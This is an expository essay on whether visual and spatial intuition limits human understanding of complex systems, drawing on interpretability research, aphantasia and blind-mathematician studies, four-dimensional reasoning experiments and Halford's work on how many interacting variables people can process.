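# Whether human visual intuition limits the understanding of complex systems, and whether AI could represent what people cannot conceive

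## The argument and its terms

People often understand a thing by picturing it. A chemistry student imagines a molecule as balls joined by sticks, and an engineer sketches how a load passes through a bridge. Both use a representation, which is a stand-in for something that helps in reasoning about it. Mental images, diagrams, equations, and patterns of numbers in a computer can all be representations. Some argue that relying on pictures limits what people can understand, and that artificial intelligence (AI), which need not work with pictures, could represent things that no person can conceive.

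The argument matters in practice because current AI systems learn their methods for solving problems in training. No engineer writes down how such a system should play Go or predict the shape of a protein, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Interpretability research tries to explain what these systems have learned and how they compute their outputs. If the argument is right, there is a limit to how much this research can explain.

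### The five premises

1. Human reasoning depends on visual and spatial representation: people think by picturing things or by placing them in an imagined space.
2. Such a representation holds only a few parts, or a few dimensions. (A dimension is one independent number needed to specify a state.)
3. Systems with many interacting components, such as a living cell, therefore exceed it.
4. AI systems represent things as long lists of numbers and have no such limit.
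5. AI systems may therefore hold representations that people cannot grasp, and interpretability may fail where it matters most.

Premises 3 and 5 are really inferences, and either can fail even if all the premises before it are true. For example, someone who cannot picture a cell might still write equations for one.

The mathematician Richard Hamming suggested an early form of the argument's conclusion in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* (1980). To partly explain why mathematics describes the world so well, Hamming proposed that evolution favoured creatures with good mental models of their surroundings. Such creatures would think well about things of roughly their own size and badly about the very small and the very large. Hamming added that dogs smell odours that people cannot and that some wavelengths of light are invisible to us, so nobody should be surprised by the remark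 "Perhaps there are thoughts we cannot think."

Hamming offered this as a possibility, supported by an analogy but no evidence. The analogy is weak because lacking a sense is different from being unable to think a thought. People cannot hear a dog whistle, but they can record it, measure its pitch and explain why the dog responds. Hamming's own essay also describes people getting past their intuitions. Mathematicians invented vectors when single numbers failed to describe forces, and complex numbers turned out to be central to quantum mechanics, a theory of the very small. But the essay also repeats a parable by the astronomer Arthur Eddington that supports the idea of human limits. In it, some men fish with a net and conclude from their catch that the sea contains no fish below a certain size. Similarly, science may have succeeded on the problems that happened to suit human minds.

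In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument to machines. He argued that human thought relies on sensory systems that evolved for other purposes, and that programmers, who have no sense for code like their sense for shapes, must rely awkwardly on abstract reasoning. He suggested that a mind with a sense for code might program better than people do even if its general intelligence were fairly primitive. Yudkowsky also listed freedom from short-term memory overflow among the advantages of computer programs, but warned that a program's advantages would not automatically carry over to a real AI.

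The neuroscientist Anthony Zador's essay *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* (The Transmitter, 2026) comes closest to the whole argument. Its standard example is the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which captures the electrical spike of a nerve cell in four variables. A person can run a theory that short in their head, and running it produces the feeling of understanding. AI models can hold vastly more, so their internal models can be far less compressed and far harder for people to read. Zador doesn't mention pictures. His reasoning needs only a limit on how much a mind can run at once, so if premise 1 turned out to be false, most of the argument would still hold on premise 2.

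The evidence on premise 1 comes from people who report having no mental images but still reason. They matter because a person might keep track of a spatial layout, such as what is above or inside what, without seeing it in the mind's eye. For premise 2, the relevant experiments measure how many interacting variables a person can handle at once.

The cell is the main test of premise 3, and some biologists already accept the premise. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome's Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) reports that gene regulation, the switching of genes on and off, is so complicated that some biologists wonder whether anyone will ever fully understand it, and that some are counting on AI to do the analysis instead. Wendy Bickmore, a genome biologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the magazine that the genome's workings are understandable and that the field is converging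 on a shared framework, though many details are still missing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supports premise 4. He called AI potentially the "perfect description language for biology" in a talk reported in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* (2025). In a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he argued that most things in nature have a stable structure that survived over time, so there should be some pattern in them for a network to learn. AI models of proteins, genomes and cells show how far that holds. But he also said there that every finite system has limited time and memory and must specialise to some degree. The phrase "no such limit" in premise 4 is therefore too strong, but "a much higher limit" is defensible and enough for premise 5.

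Premise 5 draws on the widest mix of cases, including patterns that specialists do not see in medical images, small networks that add and count, chess concepts that grandmasters tried to learn from a machine, a computer-checked proof too long for anyone to read, and the concepts inside language models.

### Networks, activations and features

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many rounds of simple arithmetic. If the input is a photograph, the first list gives the brightness of each pixel. Each round, or layer, multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative results with zero) and passes the results on. The last layer's numbers are the output, perhaps one score for "cat" and another for "dog". In training, an automatic procedure runs the network on many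 examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations.

Suppose a small network represents every animal with three activations, which happen to stand for size, swimming ability and tameness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A cat is (2, 1, 9), a dog is (4, 6, 9) and a shark is (8, 10, 0). These numbers place each animal at a point in three-dimensional space, just as two distances along the walls and a height give a position in a room. The distance between two points measures how different the animals are. The cat and dog are about 5.4 apart, the dog and shark 10.6, and the cat and shark 14.1.

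A feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, often as a direction in the space of those activations. In this room, tameness is the direction straight up. "Suitable for a small flat" could be a slanted direction, towards tame and away from large. An animal's score along it is its tameness minus its size, so the cat scores 7, the dog 5 and the shark −8. No single activation represents suitability, but the network can still use it, because the next layer only has to do the subtraction.

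Now let there be 3,000 activations. Nobody can picture a room with 3,000 directions at right angles to one another. The distance between two points $a$ and $b$ is still

$$d(a,b)=\sqrt{(a_1-b_1)^2+(a_2-b_2)^2+\dots+(a_n-b_n)^2}$$

with 3,000 terms under the root where there used to be three. A patient schoolchild could work it out. The feature calculation survives in the same way, as a longer sum. So premise 2 can be entirely right about pictures while people go on reasoning about spaces that they cannot picture, by means of symbols, and a good deal depends on how far that gets them.

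In a real network, unlike the toy one, nobody labels the activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists could not see and had to posit and then find. Following earlier work by Jacqueline Harding, they set three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property such as fur. The pattern must carry information about fur, but a correlation alone is not enough. The network must also use that information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. Finally, misrepresentation must be possible, so if a researcher copies the "fur" pattern into the activations for a shark, the network should become more likely to treat the shark as furry.

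Researchers can run that kind of experiment at will. They know every weight, and they can compute every activation and repeat any trial exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. Networks are still hard to understand, which counts against the idea that better measurements alone will make a complex system clear.

### Four meanings of "understanding"

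Much of the dispute over premises 3 and 5 arises because "understanding" can mean at least four things: picturing something, predicting it, explaining it, or checking a claim about it. The planets are a good example of how people can do some of these without the others.

Anyone can picture a planet going round a star, but they can't predict where it will be next March from the picture alone. Ptolemy's astronomers could, using a system of circles stacked on circles. Zador recounts that this system gave impressively precise positions for a thousand years, even though it wrongly put the Earth at the centre. Newton explained the motion with one law of gravitation that also covers falling apples and the tides.

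An explanation answers a why-question. The kind that matters most for AI is the mechanistic explanation, which describes how a system's parts and their interactions produce its behavior. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) showed that accurate prediction can fall far short of explanation. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on simulated orbits, and it predicted the planets' paths accurately. In Newtonian mechanics, those paths depend on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, but tests showed that the network had little tendency to extrapolate from these quantities. When the researchers trained it further to output the force on a planet, the forces implied a nonsensical law of gravitation that differed between subsets of the data.

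The result comes from one network trained only on orbits, so it cannot show that AI in general predicts without explaining, but it does show that accurate prediction is poor evidence that a network contains an explanation. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the law failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens (units of training data), and looks for the reason in inductive biases, a network's built-in tendencies to favor some patterns over others.

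Checking is the achievement people most often forget. A check can establish that a claim is true without showing why. For example, anyone told that 8,051 is 83 times 97 can confirm it with pencil and paper, even if they don't know how to find the factors.

Writers on biology use "understanding" for different items on this list. *The new era of predictive biology*, in The Biologist, describes predictive biologists who equate understanding a system with predicting its future state. Semafor wrote in July 2026 that future therapies would come from pattern recognition at scale and not from a human-like understanding of science, which treats prediction and understanding as alternatives. The Santa Fe Institute's summary of an essay by its president, David Krakauer, describes a schism between the two. A Chemistry World column objects to leaving biology to AI, arguing that often only true understanding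 leads to effective outcomes. A model that predicted a cell perfectly but that nobody could interpret would refute premise 3 under the predictive biologists' definition and illustrate it under Krakauer's. Krakauer's stricter definition suits the argument better, since premise 3 is about what people can explain, and a machine's prediction does not give anyone an explanation.

### Four obstacles

People can fail to explain something for quite different reasons.

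- **Perceptual:** the pattern cannot be seen. Some petals carry ultraviolet markings that are invisible to the human eye.
- **Capacity:** too many parts interact at once. A human gene may answer to many enhancers (stretches of DNA that help switch it on), each of which needs its own cocktail of proteins.
- **Length:** the account is too long to go through. A proof can run to millions of lines, every one of them easy.
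- **Conceptual:** no translation into human terms exists. The example has to be imaginary: a machine plays a winning move for a reason that no teaching could ever convey to a player.

The first three obstacles have familiar remedies. A camera with the right filter brings out the petal's markings. Notation, diagrams and a division into sub-systems reduce what a person must hold in mind at once, though a system whose parts all depend on one another may be hard to divide. A computer can check a long proof, and a mathematician can look for a shorter one. These remedies may fail in a given case, but it makes sense to try them. A true conceptual obstacle would have no remedy, and those who hold that human minds can in principle understand anything deny that such obstacles exist. The strong reading of premise 5, on which people can never understand some representations, requires an obstacle of this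 kind. On a weaker reading, interpretability researchers run out of time or patience before they reach the parts that matter, and obstacles of capacity and length would be enough to cause this.

### Machine-only and alien concepts

A concept here is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps a person or machine classify, predict or act. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished expert players. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suggest that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern on the board that people had not thought of, and say that nobody yet understands what it was.

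Ayonrinde and Jaburi put the matter in terms of sets. Let $C_M$ be the machine's concepts and $C_H$ the human ones. If $C_M$ lies wholly inside $C_H$, people can follow every concept that the machine uses. Otherwise there is a remainder, $C_M \setminus C_H$, of concepts that the machine has and people lack. These are machine-only concepts. Some of them may become clear with effort or a good explanation. The rest are the alien concepts:

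$$C_A \subset (C_M \setminus C_H)$$

A concept counts as alien only if it matters to what the machine computes and is effectively untranslatable into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi introduce $C_H$ as the concepts "understandable" to people, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that people could come to understand some concepts outside $C_H$. The notation is consistent if $C_H$ means the concepts that people have now.

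Suppose a network sorts animal photographs using fur, fins, whiskers and a fourth feature, $q$, that nobody has a word for. Then $q$ is machine-only. If a zoologist studies the photographs and works out that $q$ is the sheen of wet skin, $q$ moves into $C_H$ and was never alien. If nobody can work out what $q$ is, but the network sorts just as well without it, $q$ is not alien either.

It is still unclear how large the remainder is. Hewitt and colleagues take it as a premise that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. They expect the gap to widen as machines overtake people, since by definition we do not yet know how to do what we cannot do. But better performance need not involve new concepts. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at multiplication using only what schoolchildren have learned. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining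 new words for machine concepts, but they allow that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, even if the description is long and cumbersome. If that is right, what looks like a conceptual obstacle is just the length of the description.

An untranslated concept is hard to tell from an untranslatable one until somebody translates it. Repeated failure to teach a concept does not prove that it is alien, because one later success would prove that it is not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore offer only a conjecture that humans can understand networks. Hewitt and colleagues use "alien" differently, describing the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero as "alien, but learnable", whereas in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms humans cannot learn an alien concept.

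## People who reason without mental pictures

Premise 1, that human reasoning depends on visual and spatial representation, combines two claims. The pictorial claim is that reasoning needs something like an inner image, with colours, brightness and a point of view. The spatial claim is that reasoning needs only a layout, which a person can learn by feeling a chair in the dark. Most of the evidence for premise 1 doesn't distinguish between the two claims.

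### Turning objects in the mind

In the classic experiment, described in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed each of eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Every drawing depicted ten cubes joined face to face in an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, both drawings showed the same object, usually from different angles, and the subject had to pull a right-hand lever. In the other half, the second object was a mirror image of the first, and the subject had to pull a left-hand lever. A mirror image has all the same parts, so nobody could find the answer by spotting one odd feature.

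Response times rose in a straight line with the angle between the two objects. People took about 1 second when the objects already lined up and 4 to 6 seconds when they were 180° apart. The average slope corresponds to turning an object at roughly 60° per second, so for an angle $\theta$ in degrees the time in seconds is about

$$t(\theta)\approx 1+\frac{\theta}{60}$$

The subjects took about two seconds to compare two objects rotated 60° apart, and about three seconds when the objects were 120° apart. All eight said they imagined turning one object until it matched the other, and that they could not do this faster than a certain speed.

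Another of their results matters more for premise 1. Some pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the paper, like the hand of a clock, and others by a turn in depth, like a revolving door. A turn in depth makes some lines in the drawing shrink and some corners open out, so it should be harder for someone mentally turning a copy of the drawing, but subjects were no slower with turns in depth. Whatever they were turning had the object's three-dimensional shape, which already suggests a spatial model more than a flat picture.

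Shepard and Metzler never told their subjects to use imagery, and some researchers doubt that the task involves it at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Others accept that people use imagery but think they compare the objects piece by piece rather than rotating them whole.

These doubts belong to a long dispute between the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Kosslyn held that mental images are like pictures, in which parts of the image stand for parts of the object and distances in the image reflect real distances. He expected people to take longer to scan between places that are further apart on an imagined map, and longer to make out details on an object they imagine as small. He also expected mental imagery to involve visual areas of the brain. Pylyshyn held that the underlying representation is more like a list of statements,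 such as "the second bend goes up". He argued that people take longer to imagine a big turn because they know that real objects take longer to turn further, and they reproduce that delay. If so, response times should change with people's beliefs and the wording of the instructions.

The straight line in the 1971 data fits both accounts, since a person could also update a description in small steps. Testing people without mental images looked like a better way to distinguish the two. Such people should do badly at mental rotation if it depends on picture-like images, but they have no obvious reason to if it depends on descriptions.

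### A map of birds

Some of the best evidence for the spatial version comes from brain scans. Grid cells are nerve cells that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced spots that form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. In functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a stand-in for nerve activity, these cells probably produce a signal that varies with the direction of travel and repeats every 60°.

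Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, looked for this signal in 28 people who were thinking about birds. The birds varied in neck length and leg length, so each was a point on a two-dimensional map, and a bird that changed shape moved across it. The subjects had learned to associate certain birds with Christmas symbols. In the scanner, according to *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, they watched a bird change for one second, imagined the change continuing in the same direction for four more, and then chose a symbol. The 60° signal appeared in regions similar to those people use to navigate real places, and it was still there more than a week later.

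Later results are mixed. *The neural representation of absolute direction during mental navigation in conceptual spaces* (2021) found brain regions that track the direction from one word's meaning to another's, including two that typically track direction when people find their way around. But the vowel study, which tested whether people represent speech sounds the way they represent the birds, found no hexagonal code.

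*A non-spatial account of place and grid cells* reverses the inference by modelling a general learning process that groups similar experiences into clusters. When an animal wanders round an empty box, it covers the floor evenly, and the clusters pack into a hexagonal lattice, much as tennis balls do when dropped into a square box. Real animals are not spread evenly across the possible combinations of traits. For example, no animal as heavy as an elephant can fly. Clusters of animal concepts therefore form no grid. If this is right, the brain handles space with a general concept learner, and the bird result gives no reason to think that abstract thought depends on spatial thought. The bird task was also about as map-like as a set of concepts can be, because the birds varied along two smooth dimensions and there was nothing else to learn about them.

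### Aphantasia

Quanta Magazine's *What Happens in a Mind That Can't 'See' Mental Images* describes a seminar where the speaker asked everyone to imagine an apple and rate how vividly they saw it. Sarah Shomstein, a vision scientist at George Washington University, could think about the apple's taste, its shape and how light might hit it, but she saw only black. The neurologist Adam Zeman had named this condition aphantasia in 2015. He had earlier published the case of a man who lost his mental images after a heart procedure, and then heard from about 20 people who had never had any. The Quanta article reports that 1% to 4% of people have aphantasia, while *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* (2025) gives 2% to 5%.

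Researchers usually identify aphantasia with the Vividness of Visual Imagery Questionnaire, which asks people to visualise scenes such as a rising sun and rate the result against normal vision on a five-point scale. People with the same imagery might describe it differently, so a low score might reflect a more modest description rather than weaker imagery. A single rating can also hide differences among people who do visualise. *Vividness of mental imagery* (2026) points out that many experiments assume people see their images in front of them, although some may visualise well and still be unable to place an image on a screen.

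Scientific American's *Many people don't see mental images. The reason offers clues to consciousness* (2026) describes three tests that avoid this worry. The first shows green lines to one eye and red lines to the other, so that perception flips between them. Most people who have just imagined the red lines become more likely to see red, but people with aphantasia show no such bias. In the second test, most people's pupils shrink when they imagine a bright light, but the pupils of people with aphantasia do not respond. The third measures sweat while people read frightening stories, and the readings stay flat in people with aphantasia.

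In *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, the philosopher Ian Phillips (2025) doubts that these people simply weren't trying. In the pupil experiment, their pupil size still varied with the number of objects they had to imagine, which suggests real effort. The researchers in the story experiment excluded anyone who had not read and understood the text.

Although people with aphantasia really do lack mental images, they do well at mental rotation. In *Slower but more accurate mental rotation performance in aphantasia*, Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) gave a large group of them two versions of the task, one with block shapes and one with a human figure. In both, the participants with aphantasia were slower than the controls but made fewer mistakes. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* (2024) reports similar results across the literature, with accuracy equal or higher and responses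 often slower.

The man with the heart procedure, known in the literature as MX, said that he solved mental rotation problems by comparing the angles between the objects by eye. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* compares him with ten men and women of similar age and occupation. He got as many answers right as they did, but the pattern of his response times was different. Theirs rose with the angle of rotation, as is usual, apart from a dip at 180°, while his rose up to 40° and then stayed essentially flat until 160°. According to *What Is Mental Imagery Good For?*, his method made him almost 40% slower overall. A good score on a mental rotation test therefore doesn't prove that someone rotated a mental image, and psychologists who used the test to measure imagery were assuming, without having shown it, that people need imagery to solve it.

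### Scientists without images

People without mental pictures do not appear to be rare in technical work, which suggests that such pictures are not essential to hard thinking. *Aphantasia clears the way for a scientific career path* (University of Exeter, 2020) describes a survey in which Zeman's team questioned 2,000 people with aphantasia, 200 with unusually vivid imagery and 200 with mid-range imagery. More than 20% of those with aphantasia worked in science, computing or mathematics, while more than 25% of the vivid imagers worked in the arts, entertainment and other creative fields. Francis Galton noticed something similar in the nineteenth century, writing that "scientific men as a class have feeble powers of visual representation."

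The best-known case is Craig Venter, the geneticist who led a team that sequenced the human genome. Venter discovered that he lacked mental imagery when he returned to college after serving in Vietnam and competed in classes with his then wife, who had a photographic memory. He told the university that aphantasia "helps greatly to assimilate complex information into new ideas and approaches". He said he could lead teams from many disciplines, without knowing their subjects in as much detail as they did, because he grasped concepts instead of memorising facts.

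Venter worked on the kind of system that premise 3 puts beyond human understanding. His testimony establishes that a person without mental images can do outstanding work in genetics, but not that aphantasia helped him, since nobody can compare him with a Venter who had images. Leading a genome project is also different from understanding how a genome works, and his discovery story is as much about memory as about imagery.

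The survey has a similar weakness. Its participants with aphantasia came largely from the thousands of people who had contacted Zeman after reading about the condition. People who read science news and write to a neurologist about their inner life probably include a larger share of scientists and programmers than the general population. The middle-range group came from a biobank, which recruits differently, so a difference between the groups could reflect recruitment. A survey of this kind can't support Zeman's remark that aphantasia "has certain benefits" for technical workers. The exact percentage hardly matters for premise 1, though. If 20% of 2,000 people is roughly right, about 400 people do technical jobs while reporting little or no mental imagery, even if the sample overrepresents them.

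### Mathematicians, sighted and blind

Mathematics should offer better support for premise 1. Einstein said he thought in images of a "visual and muscular type", and Nautilus' *Why Blind People Are Better at Math* notes that children's mathematical ability correlates with their skill at copying designs and solving picture puzzles.

Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 people of equal academic standing in other fields. Participants heard statements, thought about each for four seconds and judged it true, false or meaningless. The statements covered algebra, analysis, topology and geometry, with general-knowledge statements for comparison. The mathematicians judged 63% of the mathematical statements correctly and the others 37%, where guessing would give 33%.

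The same brain regions became active when the mathematicians thought about any of the four fields. These regions, mostly towards the top and sides of the brain, also respond to simple sums and to the sight of numerals. Language areas were hardly involved. How easily a mathematician could visualise a statement made little difference, and the easier ones produced extra activity in only a few places. Since some of these regions respond to almost any demanding task, Amalric and Dehaene also compared easy mathematics with difficult general knowledge, and the same regions were again more active during the mathematics.

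These results fit Amalric and Dehaene's proposal that mathematics grows out of a basic sense of space and number, but they do not prove it. A scan shows which brain regions are active, and a region that helps with spatial tasks may be doing something else when a person thinks about infinite groups.

In *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018) repeated the experiment with three blind mathematicians and added a round of simpler facts.

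| Participants | When they lost their sight | Harder mathematical statements correct | Simple geometry facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | gradually, from age 3 to 10 | 66.7% | 100% |
| B | at 11 | 78.6% | 87.5% |
| C | blind from birth | 44.4% | 83.3% |
| Sighted mathematicians | – | 63% | 79.9% |

The blind mathematicians used the same network as the sighted ones, although in C, who had less mathematical training than the others, it showed up clearly only with the simpler facts. The blind mathematicians also had extra activity in areas at the back of the brain that normally process vision, and Amalric and colleagues could not determine its function. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the groups, so the study does not support the Nautilus headline.

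Three people is a very small sample, and two of them could see for part of their childhood. *Absence of visual experience modifies the neural basis of numerical thinking* (Kanjlia, Lane and colleagues, 2016) studied a larger sample of 17 people blind from birth and 19 blindfolded sighted people, but tested only basic calculation. According to Amalric and colleagues, the two groups again performed similarly and used much the same brain network.

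Being blind is also different from having no mental images. A rated many of the mathematical statements as easy to imagine. C, who was born without eyes, reported no imagery for the harder statements but vivid imagery for trigonometry and geometry. It is unclear what C meant by imagery, but it cannot have come from memories of seeing. The blind mathematicians show that advanced mathematics does not need visual *experience*, but only the people with aphantasia show that it may not need visual images either.

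The French topologist Bernard Morin, blind since childhood, worked on turning a sphere inside out. The surface may pass through itself but must not tear or form a hole or sharp crease. Pushing the two poles through each other fails because it leaves a ring around the middle that tightens into a crease. Stephen Smale proved in the 1950s that the task was possible, but finding the actual stages took other mathematicians years. Morin was among the first to work out a full sequence. Sighted people find the halfway shapes bewildering even in a good animation, but a person can learn the layout of the sheets by touch, including which pass through which and where they join.

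### Losing the picture and keeping the layout

Phillips uses the same distinction to explain aphantasia. His term "visual-object imagery" covers qualities that only sight provides, such as the brightness of a silver moon against a night sky. Spatial imagery is sketchier and represents locations, directions and shapes, which a person could also learn by touch or, in part, by hearing. He proposes that people with aphantasia often lack visual-object imagery but still have spatial imagery.

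This would explain why the laboratory tests disagree so sharply. The test with red and green lines depends on imagined colour and the pupil test on imagined brightness, and Phillips thinks that frightening stories make people sweat through similarly vivid imagery. Mental rotation requires none of this. The standard questionnaire would also miss spatial imagery, because people answer it by comparing their imagery with normal vision, and a spatial layout alone doesn't look like anything. On a different questionnaire that covers spatial imagery directly, people with aphantasia score as well as anyone else.

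In an experiment by Liu and Bartolomeo, which *Dissociating voluntary mental imagery and mental simulation* (2025) summarises, people imagined pairs of things and compared them, for example to decide whether a beaver or a fox is longer. Participants with aphantasia were as accurate as the others. They were slower with objects and faces, but not with spatial layouts. Scientific American describes a study in which people drew a scene from memory. Participants with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but placed the objects as accurately as the controls did. *Varieties of imagery and perception* (2025) cites brain scans showing that mental rotation increased blood flow in the parietal lobes, which handle spatial information, but not in the temporal lobes.

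A writer with aphantasia says in Nautilus that he pictures nothing when he reads Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The objects in the story are more like lists of facts to him, but they still have positions in space. He can imagine moving around the small boat and sitting down beside the old man, and he has a sense of the huge fish floating nearby.

A defender of mental pictures can reply that these people have them without being aware of it, and some recent evidence supports this. The neuroscientist Giulia Cabbai and her colleagues played sounds such as barking to people in a scanner, and a machine-learning program could identify the sounds from activity in the visual cortex. This worked even for people with aphantasia, who reported seeing nothing. When they deliberately tried to visualise the source of the sound, however, the program could no longer decode anything from that area.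 Joel Pearson's group did find traces when people with aphantasia tried to imagine striped patterns, but the traces were weak or altered in some way that nobody has yet identified.

Phillips raises a good question about this view: if unconscious pictures are present, why don't they affect the pupils or the balance between red and green? He may still be wrong about some people. He qualifies his proposal with "often", and he allows that some tasks call for general knowledge as well as spatial imagery. Even so, the pictorial version of premise 1 fails in its ordinary sense, because people can reason, even about shapes, without experiencing pictures. Someone could appeal instead to pictures that nobody experiences, but would then have to give up the most natural argument for premise 1, that thinking feels like looking.

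The spatial version survives all of these cases, partly because none of them tests it. MX compared angles, Morin worked on the shape of surfaces, and most people with aphantasia seem to know where things are. A person who had lost both mental pictures and the sense of spatial layout but could still do topology would count against it. Phillips thinks some people probably have good mental pictures but poor spatial imagery, and they would be worth testing too.

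### Learning to judge a fourth dimension

If people reason with layouts, those layouts might be limited to three dimensions. Calculating in four dimensions is easy, but getting a feel for four-dimensional space is harder.

Aflalo and Graziano (2008), in *Four-Dimensional Spatial Reasoning in Humans*, built a computer maze with a fourth pair of directions, named "hot" and "cold" and marked with red and blue. Players followed a corridor with three bends, one of them towards hot or cold, and at the end had to point straight back to the hidden entrance. Random pointing would miss by 90° on average. Five adults practised at home, typically for 15 minutes to an hour a day over several weeks, and the program showed them their error after every maze. They learned to point back accurately. According to Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh (2020), in *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces*, the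 five also beat two simulated players that used only three-dimensional reasoning.

In 2009 Michael Ambinder and colleagues tested people in virtual reality, with little practice and no feedback, so that they could not simply learn which answers were correct. They showed each four-dimensional object as a series of slices. A ball passing through a sheet of paper would appear on the sheet as a circle that grows and then shrinks. Similarly, a four-dimensional object passing through a room would look like a solid that changes shape. Four adults judged the distance between two corners of such an object, or the angle of one of its surfaces. The true values accounted for between 29% and 81% of the variation in their answers, depending on the person and the task. Ambinder's group concluded that the participants were using primitive, short-lived visual images rather than algebra.

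Ranxiao Frances Wang, who had worked on that experiment, later pointed out that neither result proved people can represent four dimensions. A player can solve the maze with three-dimensional information alone, and a length is one-dimensional even in four-dimensional space. Wang therefore asked three adults to judge hypervolume, the four-dimensional counterpart of volume, and their answers again rose and fell with the true values. Other researchers then disputed whether even this task requires a four-dimensional representation.

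This is hard to settle, because almost any task allows some shortcut and feedback helps people find it. The samples are also tiny. In a larger study that Ogmen and colleagues review, 12 people had up to three hours to explore a four-dimensional cube. Eight could then find their way between points in its space, three did poorly and one dropped out. The results make it plausible that some people can extend their spatial sense a little beyond three dimensions, but each experiment added only one dimension.

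## How many interacting variables a person can hold in mind

Premise 2 limits the number of parts as well as the number of dimensions. But a system with many parts isn't always hard to think about. If ten ingredients each add a fixed amount to the price of a cake, a baker can add them up one at a time, thinking about only two numbers at once. The system gets harder to think about when the effect of one part depends on the state of the others, which statisticians call an interaction.

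Suppose doctors test a drug on young and older patients. If it raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points among the young and by 10 among the old, then drug and age interact, and nobody can say how much the drug helps without naming an age. This is a two-way interaction. In a three-way interaction, as the statistics lesson *Interaction (7 of 8)* defines it, a two-way interaction differs depending on a third variable. Here the third variable is sex:

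| Patients | Recover without drug | Recover with drug | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 40% | 70% | 30 |
| Older women | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Young men | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Older men | 40% | 70% | 30 |

Among women the drug does more for the young, and among men it does more for the old. The size of the three-way interaction is a difference between two differences:

$$(30-10)-(10-30)=40$$

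To read the table correctly, a person has to consider drug, age and sex together. If the four groups are equally large, ignoring sex gives an average gain of 20 points for both the young and the old, and ignoring age gives 20 points for both women and men. Either way, the drug seems to add 20 points for everyone, but none of the four groups gains that amount.

The table also grows quickly. With $k$ yes-or-no variables there are $2^k$ combinations, so these three variables give 8 recovery rates. Adding whether the patient smokes gives 16, and a fifth variable gives 32.

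### Halford's experiment

In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues used interactions between variables to look for the limit of human processing capacity. People usually divide a problem into smaller ones when they can, and an experimenter then learns only how they handle the smaller problems. Interactions make a problem much harder to divide.

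The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading this kind of data. In each problem, they saw a bar graph of invented data on an everyday topic and had to complete a written description to match it. One description began with people's preference for fresh cakes over frozen ones, then covered how that preference differed between chocolate cakes and carrot cakes. Further variables could modify that difference. Every variable had two values.

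A four-way interaction needs more bars than a three-way one, so people might have done worse only because they had more to read. To control for this, the researchers compared each three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions, which together also had eight bars and a similar amount of text. They likewise compared four-way interactions with pairs of three-way ones.

*How much information is too much information?* (2005), by Halford's group at the University of Queensland, reports that participants' accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and that they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence dropped too, and some said that everything "fell apart" during the four-way problems and they had to go back. The group concluded that four variables are at the limit of what people can process.

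The sample of thirty people was small, but they were unusually well prepared, so most other people would probably do worse. The experiment doesn't show whether months of practice on five-way interactions would improve performance. It also doesn't support Halford's remark to the university that we could not understand a five-dimensional world, because it measured only how many variables people can relate at once. A schoolchild can calculate a distance in 3,000 dimensions by taking them one at a time.

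### Relational complexity

The theory behind the experiment comes from *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998), which proposed measuring the difficulty of a thought by the number of things it relates. "Bigger than" relates two things, and a love triangle relates three people. A proportion such as $a/b=c/d$ relates four numbers, which may be why children find proportions hard.

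Under the theory, a task's demand on capacity depends only on how many things a person must relate at once in its hardest step. Counting a box of peas takes many steps but very little capacity. Most readers get lost in "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", though it has only seven different words, because they must work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once.

Halford and colleagues also gave a test for whether a relation can be split into simpler ones without losing information. Suppose John plays tennis at the school, John plays football at the park, and Mark plays football at the park. Two lists, one of who plays what and one of where each sport is played, hold the same information, because joining them recovers all three facts. But if Mark also plays football at the school, the second list must give both places for football, and joining the lists produces the false statement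 that John plays football at the school. Other ways of splitting the facts also produce false statements, so person, sport and place have to stay together, just as drug, age and sex did.

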